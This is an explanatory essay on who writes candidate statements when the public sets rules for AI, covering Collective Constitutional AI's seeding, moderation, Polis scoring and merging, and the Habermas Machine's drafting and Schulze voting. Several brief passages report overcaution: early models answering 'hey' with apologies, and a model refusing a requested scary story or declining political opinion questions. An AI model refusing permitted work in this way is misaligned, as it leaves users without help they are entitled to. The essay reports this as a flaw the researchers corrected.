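# Who writes the candidate statements when the public sets values for AI: participants or language models

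## What is a candidate statement, and why do AI rules need them?

A candidate statement is a sentence or short text that participants in a public process approve, reject or rank. The organisers then choose the rules they will adopt from these statements. Citizens' assemblies and online consultations have long used such statements, and in recent years AI developers and researchers have used them to ask the public what rules an AI system should follow.

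The AI systems involved are mostly chatbots built on language models. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, summarise and answer questions. Organisers can now let participants write the candidate statements or have a language model write them.

Written proposals matter because developers need a standard of good behaviour when they train a model to deal with people. One common standard is a set of tens of thousands of human judgements, each made by a worker who compares two answers and marks the better one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, objected that nobody can read that many judgements and work out what the developer was aiming for. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and replaced the judgements about harm with a short list of written principles,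 which they called a constitution. They picked the principles ad hoc, for research purposes, and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a longer document with a similar purpose, and it consists mostly of direct instructions to the models behind ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make every such decision. People can debate and vote on a written rule, but somebody has to write it first.

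### One rule in several wordings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a contested political matter, such as abortion or the minimum wage. How should it answer? In the Collective Constitutional AI project about a thousand US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, list several proposals that bear on this case. One asks for "objective information expressing all sides to a question or political disagreement". Another asks for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". According to a further proposal, the AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", and should stick with facts. (The organisers reworded some submissions before others voted, so not every word need be a participant's own.)

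The three proposals sound alike, and many people would agree with all of them, but they lead to different answers. If a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a chatbot that gives all sides would present the views of employers, unions, economists who disagree with each other, and people who would abolish the minimum wage. A chatbot that gives both sides of the political spectrum would present a left-wing and a right-wing case and omit any view that belongs to neither. A chatbot that sticks with facts would report the research on jobs and prices and would not have to present anyone's argument. If the user asks whether the 1969 moon landing was a hoax, a chatbot that takes "all sides to a question" literally would present the hoax theory as one side, but a chatbot that sticks with facts would not.

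Developers have their own wordings of the rule. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by stating that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction", and commits the company to keeping it objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic's wording restricts what the model volunteers, while OpenAI's covers slant in anything the model writes.

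These are differences of framing, meaning the choice of words, emphasis and alternatives used to present a question or position. A developer's written rules and the public's views also tend to differ on politics. OpenAI compared people's rankings of chatbot answers with rankings that a model made from the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

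### How a written principle reaches a model's behaviour

Constitutional AI trains a model in two stages. In the first, researchers send the model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They pick a principle at random from the constitution, ask the model to criticise its answer in light of that principle and rewrite it, and then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes two answers to each request, and a separate model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a given principle. Those choices are used to train a scoring model, and the original model learns by trial and error to write answers that score well. Human workers still judge which answers are more helpful, but not which are harmful.

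The principle's wording is part of the question that the judging model answers. Under one principle, the model chooses the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, so replacing "polite" with "frank" would change the question. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles at this stage to label 182,831 pairs of answers, an average of more than 11,000 pairs per principle.

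The effect of wording is harder to measure. When their early models turned preachy, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. The behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing more directly by having a small language model choose between pairs of answers under each of 185 principles and comparing its choices with people's. Positively framed principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", matched people's choices better than negatively framed ones, such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable". After training, the pattern reversed, and models followed negatively framed principles well but struggled with positive ones. The test on trained models was a single case study in safety, so the reversal may not hold everywhere. If it does, the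 wording that best captures what people want may differ from the wording a model learns best.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the public's statements and the other on Anthropic's own list. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer. On questions adapted from opinion surveys about politics, the model with the public constitution seemed to decline more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its principles on impartiality. Participants had asked for balance, and some may have wanted the model to decline, since such questions ask for an opinion. The experiment shows that the content of a constitution affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single phrase, because the two constitutions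 shared only about half of their ideas.

The link between text and behaviour has since become less direct. In the post introducing its 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. Claude uses the document to produce training conversations and rank possible answers, and the company warns that the results may not always live up to the text. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for human readers, and uses many methods to train towards it. Even so, its staff revise the text when they find passages where "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior". In a public process, a winning sentence fits easily into a list of principles, but a document made of explanations also needs surrounding prose, which participants may never have voted on.

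### From a question to a training text

Any public process that sets rules for an AI system has five steps:

1. Setting the question. The organisers decide what to ask. "What rules should a chatbot follow?" and "Should a chatbot share political opinions?" invite different proposals.
2. Writing candidates. Participants, organisers or a language model word the statements.
3. Editing. Somebody discards the unusable statements, corrects others, and merges those that overlap.
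4. Voting. Participants approve, reject or rank the statements, and a counting rule picks the winners.
5. Turning winners into training text. Somebody rewrites the winners in a form that the training method can use.

The dispute over participants and models is about who writes and edits the candidate statements. The question and the counting rule also shape the result, regardless of who writes the statements.

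Organisers sometimes edit statements after the vote as well as before it, as they did in Collective Constitutional AI. After the vote, they merged similar statements, combining the "all sides" and "both sides" proposals with a garbled one ("So should always present all side of a situation"). The result was an instruction to choose the response with the most "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". This dropped the word "political", so a rule that some participants had proposed for political disagreements now covered every situation. Nobody had voted on the merged sentence. Three researchers did the merging by hand, first separately, and then settled their differences by consensus.

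Models can do this work too. Kyrychenko and colleagues used one to rewrite 185 rules from earlier research as instructions in the form "Choose the response that". When they checked the output, 88.5 per cent of the instructions needed no change. They corrected one that said to choose the response that "seems like a friend", so that the assistant, not the response, would seem like a friend.

### Participant-written and model-drafted statements

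A statement is participant-written if a participant worded it first, even if the organisers edited it later. It is model-drafted if a language model worded it first, whether or not the model worked from participants' texts. In a purely participant-written process, every statement on the ballot would start with a participant, while in a purely model-drafted one, a model would write them all and participants would only vote.

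Real processes fall between the two. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants wrote most of the statements, but the organisers added 21 of their own at the start as examples, including one that the AI should be careful about "balancing both sides" of controversial political issues. Whoever later wrote of "both sides of the political spectrum" may have seen that example. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, is closer to the other end because its language model drafts the statements that a group ranks. But the model works from opinions the members have written, and its developers tested it on questions of UK policy, not on rules for AI.

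Whoever writes the candidate statements produces a slate, the full set that participants can choose among, and nobody can vote for a rule that is not on it. Coverage is how much of what participants think appears in at least one statement on the slate. If the slate on political questions held only the three proposals quoted earlier, it would offer nothing to a person who wanted the chatbot to refuse political questions altogether, or to one who wanted it to give a frank opinion when asked. Both might still vote for "balanced information" as the least bad choice. The count would then show wide agreement despite the missing views, so a high vote is weak evidence of good coverage.

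Participants write quickly, repeat each other and sometimes leave out a word, whereas a language model can produce clean sentences. A model can also read every submission and combine several views in one statement. In an invented example, a model given the three proposals about politics might write, "On contested political questions, the AI should present the main positions fairly, get the facts right and keep its own view to itself." This statement is clearer than any of the three proposals and takes something from each.

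It also contains decisions that no participant made. "Contested" limits the rule to some questions and leaves open who decides which ones. "Main" lets the chatbot drop minor positions, although one of the originals asked for all sides. The three demands are also now in one sentence, so a participant who wants balance but would like to hear the chatbot's opinion has to accept or reject all three together. Human editors make similar decisions, as they did with the word "political". A model can make them for the entire slate before anyone has voted, and it chooses which alternatives people vote on as well as how they are worded.

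An experiment in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) suggests how much can depend on which model does the writing. Researchers gave two language models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, the same record of people's choices between chatbot answers and had each write principles that would explain the choices. The two sets predicted people's choices in new conversations almost equally well, at 65.7 and 66.0 per cent. But DeepSeek's principles focused on relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's were more about managing the conversation and giving practical advice. Nobody voted on either set, and a model working from participants' written opinions should have less freedom than one working only from choices between two answers. Even so, two drafts can both fit what people wrote and still give voters different rules to consider.

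## How much of the public's constitution did the public write?

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, is known as the project in which the public wrote an AI's rules. The press reported it that way, as in Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* uses the phrase "collectively designed by the public". In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues described participants' submissions as "consolidated into a publicly-designed AI constitution" and mentioned no other authors.

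Participants wrote most of the statements. But seven of the 21 that the organisers added drew on the constitution Anthropic already used, and staff reworded every winning statement. The organisers published their own statements, the mergers and the final text, so anyone can trace a sentence back to its author.

### Who took part

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race. Applicants also had to report that they had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilot runs without this filter, Huang and colleagues received submissions such as "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". The filtered sample was probably more interested in AI than the average American. Huang and colleagues assumed that the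 filter would not skew the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but people can hear of ChatGPT without reading about AI or discussing it.

Participants saw the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and a modified version of Polis, an open-source web platform that Taiwan's government and others have used for public consultations. On Polis, people read one statement at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers changed one rule so that nobody could add a statement before voting on 30, or on all of them if fewer than 30 were available, which cut down on repeats and nonsense.

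Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 participants is 38. The total may include votes from people they later removed as invalid. Either average is only slightly above the number of votes the rule required of anyone who wanted to write a statement.

### What the organisers put in first

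Polis has nothing to show its first visitors unless someone supplies a few statements. In *Polis*, a description of the platform by its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) call this seeding and note that it also sets the tenor of a conversation. When the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI ran pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules that fell outside the exercise.

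The organisers wrote the 21 seed statements. They labelled each one by type, such as promoting a behaviour, forbidding one, or likely to cause controversy, and aimed for an even spread. Some seeds were bland, such as one asking the AI to be "as helpful to the user as possible". Others were contentious. One asked the AI to "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and another asked it to protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Seven drew on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues call the selection "an inherently subjective exercise".

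### What the moderators took out

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They also removed requests that were technically impossible or about product features rather than values. They kept about a quarter of the statements, 275 in all. That figure seems to include the seed statements, because Huang and colleagues count several of them among the "public statements".

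The paper does not break down removals by reason, which matters because deleting a duplicate loses much less than deleting an opinion. The moderators did delete some opinions. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model, a 2023 chatbot, had no means of reporting anything, although the participant was stating a view about how an AI ought to behave. Another deleted opinion would have barred people with criminal records from using the AI.

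The moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them when they could. A participant submitted "Never sexually harass", which the moderators changed to "The AI should never sexually harass users" for the vote. In the final constitution, it became an instruction for the judging model to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The participant's ban on an act had been replaced by a comparison of how two responses would look to users.

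### How Polis sorts voters and scores statements

Polis divides participants into opinion groups using only their votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Nobody votes on every statement, so Polis fills each blank with the average of the votes that statement received. Most of the table was blank here, because a person who voted on 34 of 275 statements left about seven-eighths of their row empty.

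Each row is then a list of 275 numbers, too many to plot. Principal components analysis finds the two directions along which the rows differ most and uses them to place each participant on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together. People who cast few votes would land near the middle because averages fill most of their rows. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 34 of the 275 statements, the factor is about 2.8.

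Polis groups the people on this map using k-means clustering. The method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated ones. In Collective Constitutional AI, this produced two groups.

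The organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement rates of all the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

For each group, Polis estimates the rate as

P(agree | group, s) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and pull it towards one half when few have. The score runs from 0 to 1. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that multiplying lets even one small group keep a statement from scoring well if that group is united in opposition. In a simple majority count, a large group could outvote the small one.

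In this project a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. The score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and fails. A statement with 86 and 85 per cent scores 0.731 and passes, although average support across the two groups is almost the same. No statement could pass with less than about 72.3 per cent agreement in either group, even if everyone in the other group agreed.

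Differences this small are within the range of chance. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements and both groups, each group would have cast about 70 votes on each statement. At 85 per cent support, the standard error of a sample of 70 is about four percentage points, enough to put either of these statements above or below the cut-off. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, so the same may be true of many statements. Statements that few people had seen were also at a disadvantage. A statement with four votes in each group, all in favour, scores 0.69 and fails, while one with five scores 0.73 and passes.

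The score also depends on how Polis divides voters into groups. If support is 86 per cent in every group, the score is 0.74 with two groups and 0.64 with three. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object that any single division of voters can miss important splits. To score a statement, they propose dividing the voters once for each other statement, into people who approve of it and people who don't, and averaging the score over all the divisions. In tests on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, their measures were much more stable than Polis's own when votes were missing.

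Blair and colleagues also show that the product can favour lopsided support when the groups differ in size. Suppose one group has 70 per cent of the voters and the other has 30 per cent. If 85 per cent of each group agrees, the score is 0.7225, and the statement just misses the cut-off. If 80 per cent of the large group and 97 per cent of the small one agree, overall support is still 85 per cent, but the score rises to about 0.78. The product gives more weight to each voter in the smaller group, a choice that may be a fair way to protect a minority.

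### Where the cut-off came from

The organisers set the cutoff for public statements to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, not according to a theory of consent. They counted 95 distinct ideas in its 58 principles. Two people then independently broke the public's statements down into ideas and settled their differences by consensus, and the organisers went down the ranking until they reached 95 ideas. The last statement included had a score of about 0.723. If Anthropic's constitution had contained half as many ideas, a statement would have needed stronger public agreement to be included.

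Huang and colleagues did this because they did not know how the training method would handle a text much longer or looser than the one it had worked with before. They considered other approaches, such as keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training. In the version they chose, every included principle had equal weight, so the statement with the top score of 0.96 counted for no more than one that had barely passed. They also left any conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

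### From winning statements to training text

Staff merged overlapping statements after the vote. Participants had seen only some of the statements, so some had submitted ideas that were already there, and the organisers did not want those ideas to count double. The team disagreed about merging, since keeping the duplicates would have "better preserved majority opinions", and Huang and colleagues write that they are not sure they made the right trade-off.

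Some mergers lost little meaning, as when "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers" became one sentence that contained both. Others changed the meaning. One participant had written that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", which restricts the people who use it. Staff merged this with two statements about the AI's own goodness, and the merged statement was that the AI should be "oriented towards the good", with no restriction on users. Three statements that the AI should be kind, two of which added further qualities, became a single statement that it should be kind, honest, objective and helpful.

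The last step turned every statement into an instruction for the judging model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The organisers could have kept each statement's wording and asked the model which answer was most consistent with it. They recognised that this would involve less editorialising, but they preferred the style that had worked before.

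Rewording a rule as a comparison can make it stricter. Under one public principle, the judging model chooses the response that is "least scary". When researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Whoever wanted an AI that isn't scary may not have objected to scary stories.

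### Did the seeds make a difference?

Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have materially changed the outcome, because there were 275 statements after moderation and only the first few voters were more likely than others to see the seeds. The paper doesn't include the votes for each seed, but its appendices allow a partial test. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the finished constitution, whole or merged with participants' statements.

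| Seed statement (shortened) | Drawn from Anthropic's constitution? | Form in the public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | No | The seed's wording |
| Don't say racist or sexist things | No | Merged with two participants' statements |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | Yes | The seed's wording |
| Don't harm the user or anyone else | No | Merged with one participant's statement |
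| Act on the values of universal human equality | Yes | Merged with one participant's statement |
| Respect human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes | The seed's wording |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | The seed's wording |
| Don't threaten humanity | Yes | Merged with one participant's statement |
| Don't give information without being very confident of it | No | The seed's wording, slightly changed |

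Of the 75 principles, 66 did not come from seeds. The seeds had no great advantage in the vote. Nine of the 21 passed, or 43 per cent. The median score was just below the cut-off, so slightly less than half of all statements passed. Voters also rejected proposals that the organisers had reason to like. None of the eight seeds labelled as potentially controversial passed, and neither did one telling the AI not to act as if it were giving official professional advice, although Anthropic's constitution has separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice.

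The argument about who saw the seeds is weaker. Under the 30-vote rule, the earliest participants had to vote on every available statement before they could write one, so the first authors had read all 21 seeds. Later participants then read what those authors had written. Nor did a popular seed necessarily drop out of sight. Polis picks the next statement at random, with odds that depend on a weight:

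weight = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here A is the estimated share of voters who agree, S the share who pass, E a measure of how well the statement separates people on the map, and N the number of votes so far. The last term gives new statements extra weight. With E at zero, a statement without votes has a weight of about 5.1, against 0.7 for an old one that 90 per cent of voters agree with. The extra weight is almost gone after 30 votes, and the well-liked statement then has about three times the weight of one that only half the voters support. The nine seeds that reached the constitution were well liked, so Polis probably kept showing them.

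Seeds could also crowd out participants' wording. Moderators deleted duplicates, so a participant's statement that repeated a seed's idea would have disappeared. One participant's statement on helpfulness ("AI should help the human as much as they possibly can") survived the vote, but when staff merged it with a seed on the same subject, they kept the seed's sentence. Still, a seed's survival does not show that the idea came from the organisers, because most people who write rules for a chatbot would probably think of banning racism without a prompt.

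The effect of the seeds is clearest where the organisers compare the public with Anthropic. One principle in Anthropic's constitution asks for the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". The organisers turned it into a seed, participants voted for it, staff put it back into the training form, and it entered the public constitution in exactly Anthropic's words. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives the principle on human rights as its first example of a public principle that resembles one of the company's, and that principle was also a seed drawn from the company's text. Five public principles began this way. If about half of the 75 principles match Anthropic's, leaving out those five lowers the share only to about 46 per cent, so most of the agreement does not depend on them.

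The public constitution's principles on human rights and torture go back, through Anthropic's constitution, to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang and colleagues write that the public constitution seems largely self-generated, and the only exception they name is a principle that echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They also give two examples of conflicting public statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty. The disagreement in the votes was real, but both examples are seed statements, which the organisers wrote.

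The evidence supports Huang and colleagues on the features that set the public constitution apart. Ten of the statements that staff merged were about objectivity and bias, and none of the ten was a seed statement. The one seed statement on political balance was not included in the constitution. Three of the winning statements mentioned disability, but no seed statement did.

### What the public asked for

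Besides covering objectivity and accessibility, the public constitution has more principles that ask for good behaviour than ones that forbid bad behaviour. Anthropic's text has more that forbid bad behaviour, and it covers some matters that the public's does not, such as whether a response would be suitable for children.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share of voters who agreed and the share who disagreed, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 80 per cent in favour and 5 per cent against. Statements such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister" got little support. Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines. That is possible, but few people will vote against an AI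 that is "as truthful as possible", and they concede that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

### What happened to the model

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. To save time and computing costs, they made both the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model in Anthropic's 2023 range.

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and the gap was especially large on disability. That fits the public's principle on accessibility, although the experiment can't show that this principle was the cause. Huang and colleagues describe the overall difference as clear but small. Compared with the released version of Claude Instant,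 the public model showed less bias on six of the nine dimensions.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model scored 72.3 per cent and the other 72.4. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the public model scored 85.6 per cent and the other 85.2.

Human raters also compared the models in conversation. In the October 2023 announcement, Huang and colleagues reported no significant differences in helpfulness or harmlessness. But in their 2024 paper, they reported that the model with Anthropic's constitution led on harmlessness by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and called the gap "only just statistically significant". With a 22-point gap, raters would prefer that model in about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

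OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative than the other model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model's tendency to decline such questions, which made its answers less like people's.

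These results are from 2023 and come from one small model for each constitution, and some of the models' behaviour came from training choices unrelated to the public's text. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful replies, and the researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. They also trained both models on the same set of requests, which they later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any request in it.

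## How does a language model draft a statement for a group?

In the Habermas Machine, a language model turns the opinions of about five people into short texts. The group votes on these texts, whereas participants in Collective Constitutional AI vote on one another's words. The members of the group never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. They compare it to a "caucus mediator", who meets each party in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept.

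### What the participants do

A group spends about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether the UK should lower its voting age to 16.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and people usually gave reasons as well as a position.
2. The system takes all the opinions and returns several group statements, texts meant to express what the whole group can accept.
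3. Participants rate each statement for agreement and quality and rank them all. A counting rule picks the winner.
4. Each person writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and participants rate and rank those too.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In three sets of groups, they chose the revised winner 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People may favour a text they have just spent effort on, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system received them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked those statements higher than those written without the critiques, so the critiques improved the text.

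### How the system chooses which drafts to show

The Habermas Machine uses two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. One has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and writes the drafts. The other has 1.4 billion and predicts how each participant would vote on them.

For every statement that participants see, the larger model writes 16 drafts from the question and the group's opinions. It picks words partly at random, so the drafts differ even though they are based on the same opinions. The smaller model, called a personalised reward model, uses the question and one person's opinion to score how much that person would agree with each draft. Ordering the drafts by score gives that person's predicted ranking. The system repeats this for each member of the group, counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, and keeps the winning draft.

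Participants normally see four statements in each vote, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary material. The system therefore runs four of these simulated elections before the first vote and four more before the second. It writes 128 drafts in all, shows participants eight, and discards the rest based on predicted votes before any person has read them. The number of drafts is adjustable. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, use 32 drafts per statement as their example, so participants would see one draft in 32 instead of one in 16.

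The reward model predicts each person's ranking from only one paragraph by that person in the first vote, and from that paragraph and their critique in the second. A wrong prediction may eliminate the draft that someone would have ranked first, and nobody will know. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions could be worse for people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write standard English. They also say that the original system did nothing to make the drafts differ except block exact duplicates. The same predicted voters choose all four finalists, so the finalists are likely to resemble each other.

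### The Schulze method

The simulated and real elections both use a counting rule that Markus Schulze devised. Tessler and colleagues chose it because a model that writes 16 drafts from the same opinions will produce several that are nearly the same, which can distort the result under many counting rules.

Suppose five people rank four drafts about the voting age. Drafts L1, L2 and L3 are slightly different wordings of a proposal to lower it to 16, and draft K is a proposal to keep it at 18.

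| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | L1 | L2 | L3 | K |
| Person 2 | L2 | L3 | L1 | K |
| Person 3 | L3 | L1 | L2 | K |
| Person 4 | K | L1 | L2 | L3 |
| Person 5 | K | L1 | L3 | L2 |

If only first choices counted, K would win with two votes, because the three people who want a lower voting age split their votes among L1, L2 and L3. The Schulze method instead compares the drafts in pairs. L1 beats K by 3 to 2, L2 by 4 to 1 and L3 by 3 to 2, so L1 wins. L1 would still beat K by 3 to 2 if L2 and L3 were removed.

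This property is called independence of clones. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, with nothing else in between, as all five people here rank L1, L2 and L3. Under the Schulze method, adding copies of a draft neither hurts nor helps the idea in it. Copies can hurt an idea in a count of first choices, but they can help it in a points system. Suppose that three of the five people prefer K, and that everybody ranks the others in the order L1, L2, L3. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, K gets 9 points and L1 gets 12. L1 wins because of the copies, even though most of the group prefers K, and a drafting model could cause this just by repeating itself.

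Sometimes no draft beats all the others. For example, nine people might rank drafts A, B and C so that four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. A then beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method looks for chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its weakest victory, measured by the number of people who preferred the winner. C's direct win over A has a strength of 5 and A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, so A finishes above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of only 5, so A also finishes above B and wins.

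Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, doubt that this is the right rule for finding common ground. Independence of clones covers only exact clones, so drafts that voters see as almost the same can still change the result. They also object that the method lets a slim majority override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries that voters find interchangeable and one statement that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the voters prefer the insulting statement, it wins, and the 99 neutral summaries count for no more than one.

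One recommended rule is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. It lets a group of voters block a draft if they all prefer enough of the other drafts to it, and smaller groups must prefer more of them. With five people and 16 drafts, one person could block their three least favorite drafts, and two people could block any draft if both preferred the same ten others to it. Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, and found that the Schulze method could pick statements far outside this core. Real groups may differ. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but this was an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee minorities that influence in any particular group.

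### The 2022 version

DeepMind researchers had already tried the basic method without elections or critiques. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), UK participants in groups of four or five wrote opinions on political questions. A version of Chinchilla then wrote 16 drafts of a "consensus statement", a reward model scored each draft for each person, and the group rated the best one on a seven-point scale.

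In one example, chosen at random from the statements on divisive questions, the model drafted a statement from three opinions about lowering speed limits. The first person would have left the higher limits alone but wanted lower and better enforced limits in built-up areas. The second wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The third was mostly happy with the limits and liked the lower ones near schools and parks. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate. It asked for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The call for enforcement came from the first person and the concern about pollution from the second, but nobody had mentioned education, and the statement left out both requests for lower limits.

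The statements depended on what the group wrote. For some drafts, the researchers left out one or two people's opinions without telling anyone. Those people agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but they rated its quality about the same.

To choose among the drafts, Bakker and colleagues combined the predicted scores with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns the wellbeing of several people into one number. They used a family of functions with an adjustable aversion to inequality, α:

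W = [(1/n) × (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people and u₁ to uₙ are their predicted scores. When α is 0, W is the average score, which is the utilitarian choice. As α grows towards infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so W is instead the nth root of the product of all the scores, called the Bernoulli-Nash function.

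The functions can select different drafts. Suppose one draft has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another has a predicted score of 5 from everyone. The first has the higher average (5.8 against 5), so a utilitarian system would show it to the group. The other two functions would choose the second, which has the higher minimum (5 against 1) and the higher product (3,125 against 2,401).

Bakker and colleagues' choice of function made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating of the least satisfied person. They point out that selecting by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. The 16 drafts may also have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

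The later system replaced the scores with rankings. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's, and that people could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems but lose information, since someone who mildly dislikes a draft and someone who finds it intolerable may both rank it last.

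### How the two models learned

Training for both versions of the system ran in repeated rounds. Participants wrote opinions and judged the model's drafts, the researchers trained the models on those judgements, and new participants judged the next drafts. By the time of the Habermas Machine, the training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions.

Bakker and colleagues trained the drafting model to produce statements like those that participants had rated as well written, a process known as fine-tuning. These examples were the model's own earlier drafts. The researchers considered using examples by expert human writers instead, but earlier research on summaries had found that models trained on human-written examples also copy the bad ones. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* reports that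 they tried several minimum ratings and that an average above 5 out of 7 worked best. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the drafts to take a variety of positions.

The reward model learned from agreement. When somebody ranks four statements, the ranking contains six comparisons between pairs. The reward model learns to give each statement a score, s, so that the scores account for the comparisons:

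P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

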